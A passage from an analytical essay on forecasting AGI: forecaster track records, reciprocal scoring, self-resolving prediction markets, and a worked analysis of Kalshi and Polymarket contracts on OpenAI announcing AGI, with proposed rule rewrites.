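| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, including one where they were too optimistic. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. But Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct starting figure, the growth rates they expected would have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

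Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. It raised three, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. The Brier score on these is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. OpenAI abolished the fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The forecast there was 40%, so the overall score would have been better than 0.25 if the question had resolved No (0.233) and worse if it had resolved Yes (0.283).

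The 2026 results are also skewed because they are incomplete. By May, AI could nearly manage software tasks as long as the LEAP experts had forecast for the end of the year. A forecast of a year's best result can be shown to be too low at any time, but not too high until the year ends.

For questions with a fixed date, there is good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before 2025. The evidence for 2025 is much weaker, at least among people who follow AI closely. None of these studies tests a forecast ten years ahead.

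### Short questions as a stand-in

One response is to judge forecasters on many questions that resolve soon, and give more weight to the long-range views of those who do well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It cites a project by Jacob Steinhardt in which both researchers and superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores in the first year. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

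A tournament needs many questions. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 to tell a consistently good forecaster from a lucky one. Related questions count for less, and Metaculus proposes giving each question in a group of *N* related ones a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

If AI benchmark questions are so closely related that ten count as about three independent ones, a tournament would need more than 300 of them to provide the equivalent of 100 independent questions. Smaller sets give noisy results. In Metaculus' comparison, the questions were equivalent to at most 47 independent ones, and the leading AI forecaster's average score against professional forecasters had a 95% range from −14 to +28.

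The greater difficulty is that skill on short questions may not carry over to long ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so listening only to the accurate people wouldn't have settled the disagreement about those risks. Nobody can check yet whether the accurate people are also better at long forecasts.

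In the 2025 survey, too, people who expected powerful AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same. Some of them may agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. As with Yudkowsky's and Christiano's olympiad forecasts, a result is stronger evidence for one camp over the other when their probabilities were further apart. If one camp gives each of ten independent benchmark questions 70% and the other gives 65%, even ten Yes answers in a row favour the first by only about two to one. A single Yes on a question they put at 60% and 20% favours the first by three to one. Questions about how much companies pay for AI, or how many people they hire, probably divide the camps more than another benchmark would.

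The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, well above the median. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it wants to use such differences to find out who is most accurate on these questions, and to learn what those people believe about other topics.

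### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to score a long-horizon forecast immediately by comparing it with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into separate panels. Each forecaster predicts the other panel's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is.

A forecaster who must predict another panel's answer, and who expects that panel to research the question carefully, should do best by researching it carefully herself. This incentive depends on her expecting careful research from the panel. Suppose three people win a prize for giving the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any work, and they would win either way. Karger and colleagues show that this lazy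 agreement stops being stable if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer and knows that at least one participant always does that work.

In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and the reciprocal group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the control group.

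This is good evidence that people will work to predict a well-informed panel. But the superforecasters in that panel were themselves competing for accuracy on real outcomes, so they had a reason to be right. Two panels that score each other on AGI by 2040 have no such incentive. A second study used two panels of a dozen skilled forecasters, who estimated how policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. Their answers converged, and the authors thought the resulting recommendations held up in hindsight. Convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because the method rewards agreement.

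When forecasters are scored on how closely they match another panel's median, the main weakness for AI questions is that they are rewarded for repeating a bias that both panels share, or that they suspect in the other panel. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but expects the other panel's median to be 15% does best by answering 15%. In 2022, someone paid to match the superforecasters on AI benchmarks would have had to ignore whatever made the experts more optimistic, and would have been less accurate as a result.

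Private information causes a similar problem, since forecasters are rewarded for ignoring a fact that the other panel won't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large panels whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large panels help with obscure articles but less with an unreleased AI model, where the chance of discovery may be close to zero for everyone outside one company.

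*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using such scores alongside ordinary accuracy, including to judge which short-run questions are informative about long-run risks.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Markets can use the same idea. Traders bet on a long question, and the market closes at a random time and pays according to the final price instead of the real outcome, so nobody's money stays locked up for years. The closing time is random because, if traders knew it, the last one could set the price that determined her own winnings.

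The danger is that traders will ignore the question and try to guess what others will guess. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that they won't, because the question is the only thing all traders can expect to have in common, so answering it honestly is the easiest way to coordinate.

In one experiment, six people traded in groups of three on the share of black balls in an imaginary urn. Everyone received the same kind of evidence, balls drawn at random. Ten markets paid on the true share, and ten paid on the final price, which required no real outcome. The average squared error was 0.033 for the first kind and 0.012 for the second, but most of the difference comes from one round, in which a market paying on the true share closed at 72% when the truth was 28%. Without that round, the errors are 0.014 and 0.013.

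Four of the six participants could explain afterwards how the two kinds of market differed. The instructions also told them that the final price would represent the market's judgement about the urn, which may have prompted them to answer honestly. Ahlstrom-Vij's follow-up, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the average accuracy of the two kinds was "practically equivalent". Urns are a favourable test, however, because nobody has strong feelings about them and the evidence is easy to interpret.

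Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the idea a firmer basis. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast the market ends with some small fixed chance, for example 2%, which would give 50 forecasts on average. The final forecast *r* serves as the answer, because the last person has seen everything that came before. Someone who moved the forecast from *p* to *q* receives

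r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The last few people receive a flat fee instead, because they would have the best chance of misleading the person whose forecast sets the payments.

If a trader moves the forecast from 30% to 50% and the final figure is 60%, she earns 0.17. If later traders ignore her and the final figure is 30%, she loses 0.08, even if the event later happens. So she should be honest only if she expects later traders to recognise good evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable outcome when everyone is rational, starts from the same prior beliefs and holds independent pieces of evidence. These assumptions are close to the usual ones for ordinary prediction markets, but shared prior beliefs are doubtful for AGI, where people disagree about what kind of evidence would count.

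*Carroll Mechanisms* adds that traders must not care about the outcome and that forecasts must not affect it. Neither condition is safe to assume for a number that journalists quote and companies would like to influence. If a tenth of the traders want a high number and arrive at random times, there is a one-in-ten chance that one of them sets the answer. It would also be hard to open such a market to anyone, since one person could return under several names.

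*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical that markets can work at all when no real outcome will settle the bets, because a price not tied to an outcome resembles a bubble. One apparent success was a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which got 75% of the results right. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. But the traders had expected real results when they placed their bets, so the case doesn't show how people trade when they know that none will come.

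Another design, which Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams attribute to Graefe and Weinhardt, settles a long-range market on the price in a separate market for experts. This makes the outcome harder for ordinary traders to manipulate, but the organisers must know who the experts are. On AI, the obvious candidates are researchers and superforecasters, and the two groups' forecasts have differed by more than a decade.

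An organiser could partly tie the market to reality by drawing lots at the close, so that it sometimes stays open until the real outcome is known and otherwise pays out at the closing price. Suppose there is a 10% chance of staying open, and a trader who believes in a 40% chance of AGI expects the closing price to be 15%. Her best forecast is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 15, or 17.5%. She would move the price only a little, although it would creep further if later traders reasoned the same way. With a 50% chance of staying open, she would forecast 27.5%, but half the time her money would be locked up until the real outcome.

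## A worked example: the Kalshi contract on OpenAI and AGI

In June 2026, a YES contract on OpenAI achieving AGI "before 2030" cost about 45 cents on Kalshi. That price is compatible with a 58% or a 25% chance that OpenAI builds AGI this decade, depending mostly on what the reader expects OpenAI to say. Taking the price at face value would give a 45% chance.

### The rule and the price

The contract's title is about achieving AGI, but YES pays only if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has "attained AGI", according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing in a crypto wallet that carries Kalshi's markets. The rule doesn't define AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for the outcome, so the company that builds the system also decides what the term means and makes the announcement that settles the contract.

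Kalshi sells a separate contract for each deadline. The early 2026 prices below come from Octagon AI, a site that summarises prediction markets. Solflare lists slightly lower prices.

| Deadline | Cost of YES, early 2026 | Cost of NO, early 2026 | Midpoint | Solflare's listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16 cents | 85 cents | 15.5 | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 28 cents | 73 cents | 27.5 | 26% |
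| Before 2030 | 48 cents | 57 cents | 45.5 | 44% |

Octagon AI gave 48% as the implied probability for the last deadline, but that is only the price of buying YES. The midpoint between the buying and selling prices is almost exactly the June price, so a reader who saw 48% early in the year and 45% in June might think traders had lost confidence in OpenAI when the market had hardly changed.

The prices in Solflare's listing also imply a roughly constant annual chance of an announcement. If OpenAI has not announced AGI by the end of 2026, the chance that it does in 2027 is (26 − 15) / 85, or 13%. If it still has not by the end of 2027, the chance over the next two years is (44 − 26) / 74, or 24%, which is again about 13% a year. Traders who expected a particular technical breakthrough would probably have put more weight on some years than others.

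The contracts for 2024 and 2025 both resolved No, according to Octagon AI. Two outcomes are very little to judge a record on. The likelihood ratio favouring a trader who gave each year a 5% chance over one who gave each year 15% is only 1.25 to one (0.95² / 0.85²).

### Would "the AGI era" count?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to testing the rule when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), someone asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

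A resolver who reads the rule literally would probably resolve the contract to No, because Brockman described an era and a feeling and declined to confirm a declaration. But a company president at an official briefing speaks for the company, and the short rule gives no examples of statements that would not count.

Kalshi's sister contract is much clearer on this point. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't qualify, and "the AGI era" presumably wouldn't either. The rules name 21 sources, including the company itself, Reuters and the US regulator's database of company filings. They also ban trading by those sources' employees and by anyone with inside information. The ban is fair to other traders, but it excludes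 the people who know most about whether a company is planning an announcement.

"Any company" is a wide category, though. A private firm qualifies if two of the listed news outlets have covered its finances or profile, so a start-up looking for attention could settle the contract. In the same listing, "before 2030" is at 71%, 27 points above the OpenAI contract. An explicit announcement by OpenAI would settle both, so the 27 points are roughly the chance that another company claims AGI and OpenAI doesn't. Traders therefore expect another company to claim AGI in nearly half of the cases where OpenAI doesn't (27 out of 56).

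Brockman's point about the contract with Microsoft affects how to read the price. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without any downside, which would make a premature announcement more likely. But a formal announcement no longer achieves anything, and OpenAI can get most of the publicity by talking about an era, so it might build AGI and never plainly say so. If Nvidia's Jensen Huang is right that Astra is AGI, this has already happened once.

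### The cost of waiting

The deadline is three and a half years after June 2026. A dollar in savings at 4% grows to $1.147 over that time, so a trader who could earn that rate should buy YES at 45 cents only if she puts the chance of an announcement above 52%, and NO only if she puts it below 37%. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which reduces the net cost of waiting to 1% a year or less. At 1%, the thresholds are 47% for YES and 43% for NO.

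These ranges assume that both sides are paid at the deadline, but YES can pay out early. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI's first hardware device expires early if the event happens, and the AGI contract presumably does the same. If the announcement is equally likely at any time before the deadline, a future dollar from YES is worth 93 cents today at a 4% savings rate, compared with 87 cents if it came at the deadline. YES is then worth buying for someone who puts the probability above 48%, and NO is still worth buying only for someone who puts it below 37%.

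Other distortions are small at a price this close to 50 cents. Applying the slope of 1.32 that Le measured for Kalshi trades more than a month before closing would lower 45% to about 43%. The same slope lowers the "before 2027" contract more, from 15% to 9%. Voiding should also matter little, since Kalshi can pay out at the last traded price.

### From an announcement to AGI

Suppose the milestone is that OpenAI has built a system by the end of 2029 that the reader would call AGI. With *a* and *b* as the chances of a qualifying announcement with and without such a system, the earlier formula gives

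P(AGI) = (0.45 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

A reader who expects OpenAI to be careful might put *a* at 70% and *b* at 10%, which gives 0.35 / 0.60, or 58%. Someone who expects OpenAI to claim AGI as soon as it plausibly can might choose 90% and 30%. That gives 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

The cost of waiting can go into the same formula, by replacing 0.45 with the lower and upper limits of each range:

| What the reader expects of OpenAI | Price taken as it stands | Waiting costs 1% a year | Waiting costs 4% a year |
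|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (*a* = 70%, *b* = 10%) | 58% | 55% to 61% | 45% to 69% |
| Eager (*a* = 90%, *b* = 30%) | 25% | 22% to 28% | 12% to 36% |

With Kalshi's interest, the cost of waiting leaves a range about six points wide, while the two views of OpenAI lead to estimates 33 points apart. Even if Kalshi paid no interest, the two readers' ranges wouldn't overlap. Studying how OpenAI uses the term "AGI" is therefore more useful than spending the same time on interest rates.

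A reader can also use the formula to check whether she disagrees with the market. If she thinks OpenAI would make a plain announcement in only 40% of the cases where it had AGI, and in a smaller share of the cases where it didn't, her probability for the contract must be below 45% whatever she believes about the technology, so she should conclude that the contract is overpriced.

It's also easy to confuse the chance that OpenAI achieves AGI with the chance that any company does. If OpenAI has AGI in time in only 60% of the cases where some company does, the careful reader's 58% for OpenAI implies a 97% chance that some company has it in time. Few people believe AGI is that likely, so she would probably want to reconsider her *a* and *b*.

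Real interest rates should rise with expected growth, so they give a rough outside check. According to Roytburg, they have risen three to four points since 2021, but the economist Basil Halperin attributes some of that rise to spending by the big cloud companies, and rates are still far below what 10% growth would imply. Halperin also pointed to a paper by two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. This evidence fits 25% better than 58% if AGI is supposed to transform the economy within a few years, but it is compatible with either figure if AGI could be a system that does most office work and spreads slowly.

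### When the later deadline costs less

In June 2026, contracts on any company announcing AGI were priced at 72 cents for "before 2030" and 69 cents for "before 2031". These prices can't both be accurate probabilities, because any announcement before 2030 is also before 2031. Subtracting the "before 2030" price from the "before 2031" price gives a −3% chance that the first announcement comes in 2030.

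A trader could try to exploit this by buying YES on "before 2031" and NO on "before 2030". The pair always pays at least a dollar:

- If a company announces AGI before 2030, YES pays and NO doesn't.
- If the first announcement comes in 2030, both pay.
- If there is none before 2031, only NO pays.

At the displayed prices, the pair would cost 69 + 28, or 97 cents, but displayed prices are not offers. Suppose each displayed price is the midpoint of a six-cent gap between the best offers to buy and sell, slightly more than the five-cent gap on the OpenAI contract for the same deadline in early 2026. YES on "before 2031" then costs 72 cents, and NO on "before 2030" costs 31 cents because the best bid for YES is 69. The trader pays $1.03 for a pair guaranteed to return at least $1.

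The trade works only if someone will pay more for "before 2030" than someone else is asking for "before 2031". Even at 97 cents, a three-cent gain over three and a half years is less than 1% a year before fees, though the chance of an extra dollar if the first announcement comes in 2030 improves the return somewhat. Solflare's listing later appeared to have the prices in the right order, with "before 2030" at 71% and "before 2031" at 73%, but a mispricing of a few points could easily last for months.

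Limits on stakes also weaken the incentive to correct a long-dated price. For the OpenAI device contract, Kalshi sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 on each outcome for each member. If a trader on the AGI contract spent the same amount on YES at 45 cents and was right that the contract was worth 55 cents, she would expect to make about $5,600 in three and a half years, which wouldn't pay for much research into OpenAI's plans.

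### The same announcement on Polymarket

Polymarket's contract for 2026 pays if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI by the end of the year. The main source is OpenAI, but the rules also allow a consensus of credible reporting.

Very few people trade it. Around 10 June, Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, listed $78,000 of trading by 504 traders since the contract opened. The 25 latest entries covered six days and came to less than $300 in total, even with some trades listed twice, once for each side. The largest was $104. Struct listed $358,000 of trading by 1,000 traders for the 2025 contract, where NO last traded at 99.9 cents.

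YES traded between 11.5 and 13 cents in those six days in June. At the end of 2025, The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket. Huang's podcast claim in March had no lasting effect on the price. Traders were right to ignore it, because Huang doesn't represent OpenAI.

But the price should have fallen anyway. If a 13% chance is spread evenly over a year and nothing has happened by 10 June, about 7% is left. Either traders had come to think the event was more likely in the second half of the year, or too few of them cared enough to sell. According to Struct, about $9,000 was available to trade against, so the second explanation is at least as good as the first.

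Brockman's remarks in September were a harder case for this contract than for Kalshi's, since he is clearly an official representative and many outlets reported his closing line. Suppose YES was worth 5 cents the day before, and traders then gave a 10% chance that UMA's voters would accept the remark as an announcement. The contract would have been worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 cents, almost triple its earlier price, because of uncertainty about how voters would treat one sentence.

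### Rewriting the contract

The easiest fix is to change the title to "When will OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI?" Kalshi could also copy the explicit wording and the list of excluded phrases from the sister contract. Both changes are easy, and together they would prevent most misreadings. But they wouldn't narrow the gap between 25% and 58%, because the contract would still depend on what OpenAI chooses to say.

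Narrowing that gap takes an outside judge. Kalshi has done this for AI before, in a contract whose only source was LMSys, the research group that started the chatbot leaderboard now called Arena. A leaderboard ranks models against each other, so it can't show that any of them is AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is a better candidate, because it already has a definition of AGI. A contract based on it could read:

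> Will most LEAP experts agree that AGI existed before 2030? This contract resolves Yes if the Forecasting Research Institute reports by 31 March 2030 that more than half of the AI experts who answered its survey said that a system meeting the institute's spring 2026 definition of AGI was commercially available on or before 31 December 2029. Later changes to the definition do not count. A company's own claim to have built AGI does not settle the question. If the institute has stopped running the panel, or fewer than 30 experts answer, the five judges named below will vote on the same question. If they cannot, Kalshi will pay out at the average price over the final 30 days. Panellists, judges, staff of the institute and employees of AI developers may not trade.

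Suppose this contract traded at 30 cents. One reader might think the experts would be slow to agree, and choose 75% for *a* and 2% for *b*. Another might expect them to be too quick to agree, and choose 90% and 10%. Their answers are 38% and 25%, a gap of 13 points instead of 33.

The main drawback of the improved rule is its complexity. Anyone can check the present rule by reading OpenAI's website, while the new one requires a survey that somebody has to fund, and the contract may take three more months to settle. The LEAP definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so no expert can check directly whether a system meets it. The panel would vote on a general impression, and traders would be forecasting that impression. A longer and duller rule would probably also attract fewer traders, and trading is already thin.

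Some readers, including investors and journalists, want to know what OpenAI will say, and the old contract is better for them. Kalshi could list both contracts with the same deadline. If the announcement contract traded at 45 cents and the expert-agreement contract at 30, the prices would imply at least a 15% chance that OpenAI announces AGI and most of the experts don't agree.
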